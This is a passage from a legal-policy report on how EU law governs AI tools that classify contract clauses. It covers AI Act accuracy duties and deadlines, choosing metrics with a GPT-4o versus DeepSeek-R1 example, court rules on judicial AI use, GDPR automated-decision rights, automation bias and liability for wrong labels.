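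This objection is stronger for tools that consumers and employees use alone than for a law firm's review tool. It does not mean that every consumer chatbot should carry the full duties of a system used by courts. But under the current list, a tool sold specifically to tell employees whether their contracts are lawful carries none of the high-risk duties, which is hard to justify given the risk to the people who rely on it. Other law, such as data protection and liability rules, still applies to such a tool.

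The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses without a new act of Parliament. A new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission could therefore add contract advice for consumers only if it counted as part of the administration of justice or fit into another area. Otherwise, only the EU's legislators could add it.

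### When the duties begin

The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which the EU adopted on 8 July and published on 24 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems that are products or safety components of products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

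If a provider first supplied a system before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. If courts count as public authorities here, that deadline should apply to a tool like Frauke, provided it is in use before December 2027 and keeps its design. An unchanged system for a private arbitration institution would have no deadline.

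The extra time covers every copy of the same type and model, including copies sold after the cut-off date, so providers have a reason to put a first copy on the market before December 2027. For tools built on language models, keeping the extra time will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change of design. The regulation does not settle this, and providers replace their models often enough for the question to arise well before 2030.

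Article 27 will require public bodies and certain other deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that this duty also applies from 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027.

Most of the technical standards that caused the delay have still not been published. Providers that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that it covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standardisation bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

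## How accurate does EU law require a tool to be?

EU law sets no minimum score for a legal classifier. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Each provider chooses the metric, the test data and the pass mark, and usually checks its own work. The European standard that should give more guidance is still at an early stage.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Act imposes no direct accuracy duty on any other category of AI system, so a clause classifier made for judges will have to meet this requirement, but the same program sold to law firms will not.

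In statistics, accuracy is the share of correct answers, but the Act uses the word more broadly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines it as a system's capability to "perform the task for which it has been designed" and treats statistical accuracy as only one possible metric. A program designed to find void clauses for a judge fails completely if it always answers "valid", no matter how many of its answers are right.

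Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) note in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the appropriate level of accuracy also depends on the state of the art. The Commission's decision describes the state of the art as what the field accepts as good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. A provider does not have to match the best score in a new paper, but the required accuracy can rise over time. A recall of 0.80 was good for a 2024 model but may be too low for a product sold in 2028.

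The duty to perform consistently is harder to meet for legal tools than for most others, because a ruling like the Federal Labour Court's on virtual options can make a program's answers wrong even though the program has not changed. Article 15 does not mention changes in the law, but a provider could hardly call such a program consistent without updating it.

### What the provider has to document

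Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to name the metrics used, explain why they suit the system, and give the expected accuracy both overall and for particular persons or groups. The last requirement is hard to apply to a clause classifier, because the program assesses texts, not people. However, a provider could report separate results for clauses that mostly affect certain employees, such as those on part-time work or parental leave. Article 15(3) also requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy levels and metrics, so a court that buys the tool will see them.

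The provider of a tool made for judges assesses for itself whether the tool meets these requirements, as most providers of high-risk systems are allowed to do. No outside body checks the tool before it is sold, but national market surveillance authorities can examine the documentation later and impose fines of up to 15 million euros.

### The standard that is still missing

EU product laws usually state an aim and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission requests a standard, the organisations CEN and CENELEC write it, and the Commission then decides whether to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard is voluntary. A company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law, which shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

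The Commission asked for a standard that requires providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their accuracy metrics and levels. "Where justified", the standard should also contain metrics for particular kinds of system, measured against defined levels. The Commission did not request a general minimum level of accuracy.

Until early 2026, the planned European standard was prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness" ("prEN" marks a draft). In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026) reported that a final working-group draft was about to go to the Commission. The committee then divided the work differently. A July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), lists Part 2 as "Transparency" and has no general part on accuracy.

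Accuracy is now assigned to Part 4, prEN 18229-4. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as the project's start date and lists no draft. Robustness became Part 5 on the same day. The names are easy to confuse because DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, although the summary below it is entirely about transparency.

A new draft needs a public enquiry and a vote, which can take a long time. The draft on quality management did not get enough votes in the enquiry that closed in January 2026, and it received 1,288 comments before it was eventually published. The draft on risk management went to enquiry in May 2026. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027 unless it is extended. The accuracy standard could still be ready before the duties start in December 2027, but a provider designing a product now cannot rely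 on that.

The finished standard may not help much with legal tools. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as "not specific to any particular sector", and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to cover procedure and leave the hard choices to providers. ISO/IEC 23282, a separate standard that was still in development in July 2026, is closer to what a clause classifier does. It covers how to select, carry out and interpret evaluations of language-processing systems.

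### Choosing a metric

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that determine whether a system counts as accurate: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, which data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold. Their example is a program that detects skin cancer, but the same choices arise for a tool that classifies contract clauses.

Suppose a provider wants to offer labour courts a tool that finds void clauses and is choosing between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, each given the lawyers' guidelines. The table uses Wardas and Matthes's published results for the 891 employment clauses. The first two rows are calculated from the recall figures in those results.

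| Metric | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct labels | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Precision for void clauses | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Recall for void clauses | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| F1 score for void clauses | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Balanced accuracy is the average recall across the three labels, so the 112 void clauses together count as much as the 697 valid ones. It is often used when one label is rare, and here it reverses the ranking of the models. A provider could credibly justify using either of the first two metrics, and so present either model as more accurate.

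### Weighing missed clauses against false alarms

Reporting precision and recall separately avoids that problem, but the provider still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. With the guidelines, GPT-4o missed about 22 of the 112 void clauses and raised about 44 false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 missed about 2 and raised about 105. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed void clause costs c, the total costs are:

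GPT-4o: 22c + 44

DeepSeek-R1: 2c + 105

The two totals are equal when 20c = 61, so DeepSeek-R1 is the better choice only if c is more than about 3.

| Cost of a missed void clause | Total for GPT-4o | Total for DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 107 |
| 3 | 110 | 111 |
| 5 | 154 | 115 |
| 10 | 264 | 125 |

If a program used in a labour court misses a void clause and the judge relies on its result, the employee loses a right. If it wrongly flags a valid clause, the employer has to defend the clause, and loses it if the judge accepts the flag. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1 would therefore help employees and harm employers. The provider decides how the two sides share the risk when it chooses a model, and neither side can influence that choice. Wardas and Matthes cite the reviewing lawyer's liability in favour of DeepSeek-R1, but that liability does not affect the employee or the employer.

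Some developers build the balance between missed clauses and false alarms into a single score. The Fβ score, a general version of the F1 score, counts a missed clause β² times as heavily as a false alarm. A provider who considers a missed clause 2.5 times as bad might set β² to 2.5. DeepSeek-R1 then scores 0.78 and GPT-4o 0.76. But GPT-4o does better if the weighted errors are simply added up, with a total of 99 against 110. The results differ because the F-score measures errors relative to the number of void clauses found, and DeepSeek-R1 found more. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that an outsider can hardly reconstruct the value judgement behind such a score, and they favour reporting the separate figures.

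The balance also depends on which clauses the judge reads. A judge who used GPT-4o and read the clauses it labelled unfair as well as those it labelled void would miss fewer than 11 void clauses. DeepSeek-R1 labelled about 293 of the 697 valid clauses unfair or void, compared with about 118 for GPT-4o. If the judge reads both groups, DeepSeek-R1 is worth its extra false alarms only if missing a void clause is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

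### Choosing the test contracts

Test clauses have to resemble the ones the tool will be used on. Contracts that reach a labour court have led to a dispute and may be older or harsher than average, and the two German clause datasets were not built to represent them. The provider also has to choose whose labels to use, since lawyers who represent employees might agree with DeepSeek-R1 on some of the clauses counted as false alarms.

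Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that developers of a skin cancer detector may need to keep all the images of one patient together, either in the training set or in the test set. Contracts need similar care because clauses from the same contract resemble each other. A developer who splits them between the two sets tests the tool partly on wording similar to its training data.

Keeping contracts together makes it harder to balance the test set in other respects. The employment dataset has 112 void clauses across 14 topics, an average of eight per topic. A test set with a fifth of the data would contain one or two for each topic. The provider has to choose which features to prioritise. If it balances the topics but ignores the type of job, the test set may contain hardly any contracts for temporary workers, and the tool could score well overall even if it did badly on clauses that affect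 them.

### Deciding what score is enough

The obvious benchmark for a tool's accuracy is the accuracy of the people who do the work now, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether that means the average person or the best one. For the employment clauses, no accuracy figure exists for either.

The threshold should also depend on how a judge uses the tool. Suppose a judge working alone overlooks 10% of void clauses, the tool has a recall of 0.80, and their errors are unrelated. If the judge reads the whole contract and then looks at the flags, the two together miss 2% of void clauses (0.10 × 0.20). If the judge reads only the flagged clauses, they miss 28% (1 − 0.80 × 0.90). The same recall could be appropriate for the first use and unacceptable for the second, so the provider would have to specify in its instructions which use it tested the tool for.

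A provider that sets a minimum recall also has to decide whether the measured value or the lower end of its confidence interval must reach it. With a threshold of 0.75, GPT-4o's measured recall of 0.80 would pass the first test but fail the second, because its 95% confidence interval starts at about 0.72. The provider must also decide whether the tool has to pass on every topic or only on average.

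### Who should set the threshold?

For now, the provider sets the accuracy threshold. The provider knows the system best and can improve it, but also profits from a threshold that its product already meets.

A standards body could set the same threshold for everyone, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that European standards usually avoid hard questions of value. The European Commission (2025) calls CEN and CENELEC "private law bodies", and it can endorse or reject their finished standards but isn't responsible for the content. The European Ombudsman, in an inquiry into how the AI Act standards are made, noted that these bodies will have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. One such choice is how many wrong flags an employer should tolerate so that one more employee keeps a right, and engineers have no special authority to make it.

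A regulator has a better claim to decide. Article 15(2) already requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, although in April 2026 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not tell whether any were being developed. An authority could test every court tool on the same secret set of clauses, which would at least make the scores comparable. It would have to pay lawyers from both sides to label the clauses and update the labels whenever the law changes.

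The court knows how its judges will use the flags, and can write a minimum recall into its tender. But an employee's chances could then depend on which court hears the case. A court also can't set a sensible minimum if the provider publishes only a combined score.

It would probably work best if the standard required precision and recall to be reported for each label, along with the number of clauses used to calculate them, and the justice ministry buying the tool publicly set the minimum scores. Employers' associations and unions could then argue about those minimums before a judge relies on the tool.

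### What an assessor could check today

Although the standard is unfinished, assessors can use *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025), which translates the Act's duties into concrete checks drawn from existing international standards, an auditing manual and research papers. The checks are either "controls", which establish whether procedures and records exist, or "tests", which measure how the system behaves. Buscemi and colleagues tried them on software that detects cyberattacks on Scania vehicles.

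The table applies five of their checks to GPT-4o with the guidelines. Wardas and Matthes ran a research experiment and were not trying to comply with the Act, but they published enough material to try the checks.

| Check | Type | Result for the employment clause experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Are the performance results traceable to the purpose and the risks? | Test | Partly: precision and recall for each label, but no threshold |
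| Do the model's confidence scores match its performance? | Test | Not possible: the model gave labels and explanations, but no confidence scores |
| Do records allow others to reproduce the system's state? | Control | Largely: dated model version, code and logs are public |
| Does anyone monitor changes in the incoming data? | Test | No: the experiment ran once |
| Can a person take over if the system fails? | Control | Outside the experiment |

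Buscemi and colleagues list only the second check, calibration, specifically under accuracy, but it is not enough by itself. A program that gave every employment clause in this dataset a 12.6% probability of being void would be perfectly calibrated, because 12.6% of the clauses are void, but it could not tell which clauses were void.

The fourth check is incomplete for legal tools because it detects changes in the data, such as a new type of contract, but not changes in the case law. When the case law changes, the correct answer is different even though the clauses look the same. An assessor would have to ask separately who monitors the case law and how quickly the tool is updated after a new ruling.

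Buscemi and colleagues do not present their list as exhaustive, and an assessor could add a test on fresh clauses. An assessor can use these checks to find out whether the provider measured its tool properly and kept records, but not whether missing 22 void clauses out of 112 is appropriate.

### Can anyone enforce "appropriate"?

The argument for the open wording is that no single accuracy threshold could work for every tool. The same Article covers skin cancer detectors, exam software and tools for judges, whose errors do different kinds of harm. A tool could also meet a fixed threshold without being useful. If the Act required 90% of answers to be correct, a program that never found a void clause would pass on AGB-DE. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work" and that regulators should focus on whether providers make their choices deliberately and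 document them.

Critics can reply that a duty is weak if the company bound by it also decides what it requires. An authority that considers a recall of 0.80 too low has no standard, guideline or judgment to cite. It may also lack the data and staff to repeat the provider's tests. If the provider follows a harmonised standard that covers only procedure, the authority will have to prove that a correctly documented score is still inadequate. Under the EU's guide to product rules, requirements should be precise enough for authorities to assess compliance even without standards, and a requirement of "appropriate" accuracy is barely that precise.

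The objection is convincing for mediocre tools but less so for bad ones. An authority could act against a provider that did not report recall, tested its tool on the clauses used to train it, or sold a tool that did no better than always answering "valid". It would have much more trouble acting against a provider that chose GPT-4o over DeepSeek-R1 and gave a reason.

German contract law shows that vague words can become enforceable over time. § 307 of the Civil Code forbids terms that "unreasonably" disadvantage the other party, and decades of rulings have made that word specific enough for two lawyers to write 24 short guidelines. Courts made those rulings because people who had signed the contracts could read the clauses and sue. But an employee whose judge used a clause classifier may never learn its error rate, because the Act requires the accuracy figures to go to the court, not to the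 parties.

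## Who may decide, and who answers for a wrong classification?

Courts in Europe may use models as aids, but the judge has to decide the case and answer for the decision. Outside court, EU data protection law can treat a computer's output as a decision in itself if people follow it almost every time. When a wrong classification costs someone money, the lawyer or company that relied on it is easier to sue than the software's maker.

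### What a fair trial requires

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair and public hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights contains almost the same guarantee, but it binds member states only when they apply EU law. A German court that examines a term in a consumer contract applies the 1993 Directive on unfair terms, so both articles are relevant. The Directive does not cover employment contracts, so a dispute about a ban on assigning wages will usually fall under Article 6 alone.

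Neither article mentions AI, but three requirements follow from them. One is that the judge must be free to reject the model's output, because otherwise the software company would share in the decision.

The parties must also be able to comment on material that influences the court. In *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), a couple sued a hospital after their daughter's death but had no real chance to comment on the medical expert's findings before he finished his report. Although the report did not bind the judges, the Strasbourg court found a violation because the judges lacked medical knowledge and the report was likely to dominate their view of the facts. The argument is weaker for an automated label on a contract clause, since judges know the law and do not normally show the parties their research. It is stronger if a judge has hundreds of similar files and adopts the labels without checking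 them.

A judgment must give reasons and answer the arguments that could decide the case. If it says only that a program classified the clause as void, the losing side has no reasoning to challenge on appeal. The judge has to explain why the clause meets the legal conditions for being void, and may use the program's explanation only after checking that it is correct.

These guarantees work better against wrong "void" labels than against wrong "valid" ones. In *Banif Plus Bank* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a court that finds a consumer contract term unfair on its own initiative must tell the parties and hear them before ruling. If a model labels a valid term void, the company's lawyer can therefore object. If it labels an unfair term valid, the judge may never raise the point, and a consumer without a lawyer will probably not notice.

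### Four sets of rules for judges

| Rules | Legal force | Tasks kept for the judge | Permitted use | What the parties learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Statute | Interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, adopting decisions | Uses that the Ministry of Justice authorises | Article 15, on courts, contains no duty to tell them |
| Council of Europe, December 2025 | Guidelines | Decisions, legal reasoning, assessing evidence | Auxiliary and preparatory tasks | Which parts of a decision AI assisted with |
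| England and Wales, October 2025 and October 2026 | Guidance and a policy statement | Outcomes, reasoning, assessing evidence, discretion | Approved tools, with every output checked | Judges need not generally describe their preparatory work |
| Cyprus, October 2026 | Binding guide | Decisions, legal reasoning, assessing evidence | Support for the judge under strict conditions | Transparency is a general principle |

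All four keep the decision with the judge. They differ in how close to the decision a model may come.

Article 15 of Italy's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* reserves "every decision" on the law, the facts and the evidence to the judge. Rivacrugnola (2026) calls this a "riserva di umanità", a reservation for humans. The statute does not specify how thoroughly the judge must check an automated suggestion, so a judge who approves a "void" label after ten seconds has still formally made the decision.

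The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, advise against delegating legal reasoning to generative AI, as well as the decision itself. They also exclude its use in cases that need a novel interpretation of the law, and recommend avoiding it where courts must develop the meaning of recent legislation. A model could then help with a well-known late-payment fee, but the court would first have to identify any novel clauses so that it could keep them away from the model.

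Cyprus takes a similar position with a stronger sanction. According to Sigmalive's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στα δικαστήρια* (2026), the guide that the country's two highest courts issued on 19 October does "not recommend" using AI to take decisions, develop legal reasoning or assess evidence. Yet the guide is binding, and a breach may be a disciplinary offence. A judge cannot easily tell from this wording whether asking a model if a clause is void, and then working through the answer independently, is misconduct or merely unwise.

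In England and Wales, AI may not determine outcomes or replace a judge's reasoning, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued on 9 October 2026, calls its approach to AI "cautious but positive". The AI Act does not apply in England and Wales, but the European Convention does.

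### Which tools judges may use

Italian courts may use only AI tools that the Ministry of Justice has authorised. AI Justice Atlas' *Italy* (2026), a survey of AI in criminal justice, lists legal research and draft templates for simple matters among the permitted uses as of June 2026. Judges may not use unauthorised general-purpose systems for strictly judicial functions or upload case documents to outside platforms. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Justice* reports that the judiciary's governing council has since agreed to give Microsoft's Copilot access to court documents, provided that problems found in a trial of the software are corrected.

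Approved tools in England and Wales must keep data in the UK and have no web access. This protects confidential files but prevents the tools from looking up recent rulings. Unless the court supplies those rulings, a tool could keep giving the old answer on a question like vested virtual options after the highest court has reversed its case law.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) advises against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That judgement already looks dated, since the leading models of 2026 outscored law students on the German exam cases in the study by Nagl and colleagues. The guidance also warns that models may present outdated or foreign law as current, which still matters even if their reasoning is convincing.

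CEPEJ also tries to protect judges from pressure to agree with a program. Under its guidelines, outputs are never binding, judges may opt out of receiving suggestions, and they do not have to justify rejecting one. If judges had to justify only rejections, agreeing would be less work. The guidelines also accept only "interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making processes", which would exclude today's language models if courts took it literally. Elsewhere, however, they allow generative AI to propose drafts in highly standardised procedures.

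For now, most reported uses of generative AI in courts are supporting tasks. In an October 2025 survey of members of CEPEJ's network, 46% of the 33 respondents confirmed that their courts used it. They mostly mentioned summaries and editorial help, and none mentioned numerical estimates of a case's outcome.

### Must a judge tell the parties?

CEPEJ says the use of AI should be disclosed, but the English guidance generally doesn't require judges to explain how they prepared a judgment. Disclosure may soon be required for witness statements and expert reports in England. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended in October 2026 that anyone preparing these documents should declare the use of AI, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026).

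Italy's AI law has a similar gap. Article 13 requires lawyers and other professionals to tell clients which AI systems they use. Article 14 requires public bodies to tell people how their AI works and to keep its use traceable, but Article 15 imposes no such duty on judges.

There is a reasonable case for treating judges differently, because they do not list the commentaries they read or the notes their assistants wrote, and a party who disagrees with the reasons in a judgment can appeal. But if a program passed a clause and the judge then never examined it, the published reasons will not show this. A party who knew about the program could ask the court to look at the clause again, so disclosure would help most with errors of this kind.

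### When a score is already a decision

Most people who receive a wrong label never reach a judge. Their main protection against automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

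Companies might try to avoid Article 22 by having one business calculate a score and another act on it. The EU's Court of Justice limited this possibility in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21; CJEU, 2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

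The court found that three conditions were met. First, "decision" is a broad term that can include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. Second, SCHUFA calculated this probability automatically from personal data. Third, the score affected the woman significantly, because a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score was therefore itself a decision under Article 22, even though the bank formally decided on the loan.

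The judgment also closed a gap. If the court had held that only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

However, the result depends on how people use a score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court relied on the German court's factual finding about what banks did. The court did not specify what percentage counts as "almost all cases". A score that staff follow 99% of the time probably qualifies and one they follow 60% of the time probably does not, but many cases will fall in between.

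### Would a "void" label qualify?

Unlike a credit score, a clause label describes a text rather than a person. In *YS and Others* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an official's file on a residence permit was not itself personal data, although it could contain such data. A software company that receives only the wording of a clause, without names or other identifying details, may therefore process no personal data. Article 22 would then not apply to that company, even if its customers followed its labels closely.

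The customer's position changes once it applies the label to a person. Suppose a claims service, a company that pursues consumers' claims for a share of the proceeds, uses a classifier to decide which cases to take.

| Use of the label | Would Article 22 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An employer checks a blank contract template | No | There is no decision about an individual |
| A claims service accepts a customer because the clause is "void" | Probably not | The customer suffers no harm, and the opposing company has no rights under Article 22 |
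| A claims service automatically rejects a customer because the clause is "valid" | Uncertain | The customer can still sue or try another service |
| An employer automatically refuses to recognise an employee's assignment of wages | Probably | The refusal can cost the employee a loan |
| An employer's staff approve that refusal in almost every case | Probably | *SCHUFA* looks at what happens in practice |
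| A lawyer reads the clause and often rejects the label | No | The lawyer takes the decision |

The third case is the hardest. A rejected customer still has the claim, so the label has no legal effect. But it may still affect them significantly if the claim is too small for a lawyer and all the available services use the same classifier, or if the time limit for suing is about to expire. Losing a 30-euro refund is probably not significant, but losing several months' wages probably is.

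Even where Article 22 applies, the employer or service may be able to rely on one of the article's exceptions if it provides safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the safeguards include the right to have a person intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken it. This would make it easier for a claims service to defend automatic sorting. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026.

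### The right to an explanation

In February 2025, the Court of Justice clarified what a person can demand after an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain, in intelligible terms, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but giving her a complicated formula is not. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs her interests against the company's.

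For the ban on assigning wages, a useful explanation could be: "The clause is void because you signed in 2023. In a contract from 2020, it would probably be valid." *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) calls this a counterfactual explanation, because it identifies a small change in the facts that would have changed the outcome. The paper favours systems that build their answers from explicit arguments and counterarguments, which a person can challenge one by one.

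A language model can write an explanation that cites a rule without having applied the rule. When Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeatedly asked models the same legal question, the models produced sound reasoning for opposite answers. A written explanation helps a lawyer test whether the answer is right, but it is poor evidence of the procedure "actually applied". A company could test the explanation by changing the date in the input, running the program again and checking that the label changes as it should if the explanation is right.

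Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. A person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Prajescu and Confalonieri expected this right to apply from August 2027, but their paper predates the 2026 amendments. Because the right depends on the system's high-risk classification, it will probably have little effect on Annex III systems before 2 December 2027.

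Article 86 does not cover customers of a claims service whose classifier is outside Annex III. The 2025 amendments to the EU directive on consumer dispute resolution fill part of this gap, because they will let parties request a human review of an automated outcome. A private claims service does not resolve disputes between two sides, so the amendments do not cover it, and its customers must rely on the GDPR, if that applies.

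### Do people catch wrong labels?

These rights depend on a human reviewer noticing errors. Experiments suggest that even experts often miss them when a program has already proposed an answer.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

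The radiologists' task resembles clause review in that an expert assigns a category after seeing a program's suggestion. But the radiologists had to choose between several categories of suspicion, whereas a lawyer can look up a rule that settles the answer. Lawyers may therefore catch more errors, at least if they have time to check it.

Legal training alone does not make people immune to suggestion. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), 52 junior German lawyers were given a shoplifting case and threw a pair of dice. They believed the result was random, but the dice were loaded to total either three or nine. The lawyers first considered whether the sentence should be higher or lower than that number of months, then chose a sentence. Those who threw three chose an average of 5.3 months, and those who threw nine chose 7.8. Sentencing leaves more room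 for such influence than deciding whether a clause meets a clear rule, but the test for an unreasonable disadvantage also leaves some room.

Other research is more encouraging about AI in particular. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last with civil servants. Participants received a prediction, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that did not match the other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert, though this does not mean that they reliably rejected bad advice. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because their experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm had helped to single out families wrongly suspected of fraud.

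Even careful reviewers will miss a void clause labelled "valid" if they reread only the flagged clauses. A company can find such errors by also giving reviewers a random sample of the clauses that passed. It can also insert a few clauses with known wrong labels and count how many the reviewers correct. Without such a check, a low rate of corrections could mean either that the tool is accurate or that reviewers are not reading the clauses carefully.

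### One wrong label and the people who pay

Suppose an employer's lawyer uses a classifier to review the company's standard contract. The program labels the ban on assigning wages "valid", and the lawyer approves it. An employee who signed in 2023 wants to borrow 20,000 euros. The bank offers her 6% interest if she assigns part of her wages as security and 9% if she does not. Her employer tells her that the contract forbids the assignment, so she takes the 9% loan and pays up to 600 euros more in interest in the first year.

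Her best claim is against the employer. Under German law, a company that uses void standard terms can be liable for the loss they cause. She has to prove that she would otherwise have obtained the cheaper loan. The employer is liable unless it was not at fault. Blaming the software would be a weak defence, because the rule against such bans has been in the Civil Code since 2021. But the amount is small, so she may never sue.

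If she assigns her wages despite the ban, the employer could lose more. The assignment is effective because the ban is void. If the employer knows about the assignment but keeps paying her, the bank can probably demand the same money again.

The employer can then seek compensation from its lawyer. German courts expect lawyers to know the statutes and the published rulings of the highest courts, and to recommend the safest course. A lawyer who missed § 308 No. 9 would normally breach that duty, whether or not they used software. Lawyers must carry liability insurance, so the employer has a good chance of being paid if it can prove its loss.

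Italian courts have also refused to let lawyers blame the program. AI Justice Atlas describes a 2025 case in Latina in which a lawyer filed briefs written largely with AI and full of irrelevant quotations. The court found bad faith or gross negligence and stressed that lawyers must check what a model writes. In a Florence case that year, a brief cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented, but the court found no bad faith.

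The lawyer's claim against the software provider is weaker and depends mainly on what the provider promised in the contract. If the provider stated that its tool finds 80% of void clauses, one missed clause does not show that the tool fell short of that rate. The lawyer would have a stronger claim if the provider had said the tool finds every void clause, or had known that its legal rules were out of date. Providers usually limit their liability in their standard terms, which are subject to the same law as the clauses their tools examine. Even between businesses, German courts can strike down terms that exclude liability for breaching a contract's essential duties.

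### Does product liability cover a lost loan?

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's computer or online, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

The employee in the example still could not claim under the Directive. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. Its preamble states that purely financial loss should not by itself trigger liability, and she has lost only interest payments. The employer cannot claim either, because it is not an individual.

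The preamble creates a further obstacle by distinguishing software from information. In *KRONE* (2021), decided under the older directive, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing dangerous health advice was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper. A provider might argue that a wrong label is also only bad information. That argument is less convincing for a classifier, because the software's function is to produce the label, but courts have not had to settle the question.

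The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault and causation, but withdrew it in 2025. People who lose money because of a wrong classification must therefore rely on national law, and the software's maker is rarely the easiest party to sue.

If the employee had asked a chatbot herself, she could not hold a lawyer or employer responsible for the answer. Under German law, people who give advice are generally not liable for damage caused by following it, unless a contract or another legal rule makes them liable. A consumer who pays for a digital product has statutory rights if it is not as promised, but the employee would have to show what the provider promised and that the answer caused her loss.

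### Is a classifier allowed to give legal advice?

In Germany, only lawyers and others with permission may provide legal services in individual cases. A bar association sued to stop a company from offering Smartlaw, an online generator that asks users questions and assembles a contract from prewritten passages. On 9 September 2021, the Federal Court of Justice held that Smartlaw was lawful because the company did not work on a user's specific legal matter. The company had written the passages for typical situations, much like the author of a book of sample contracts, and users did not expect it to examine their individual case.

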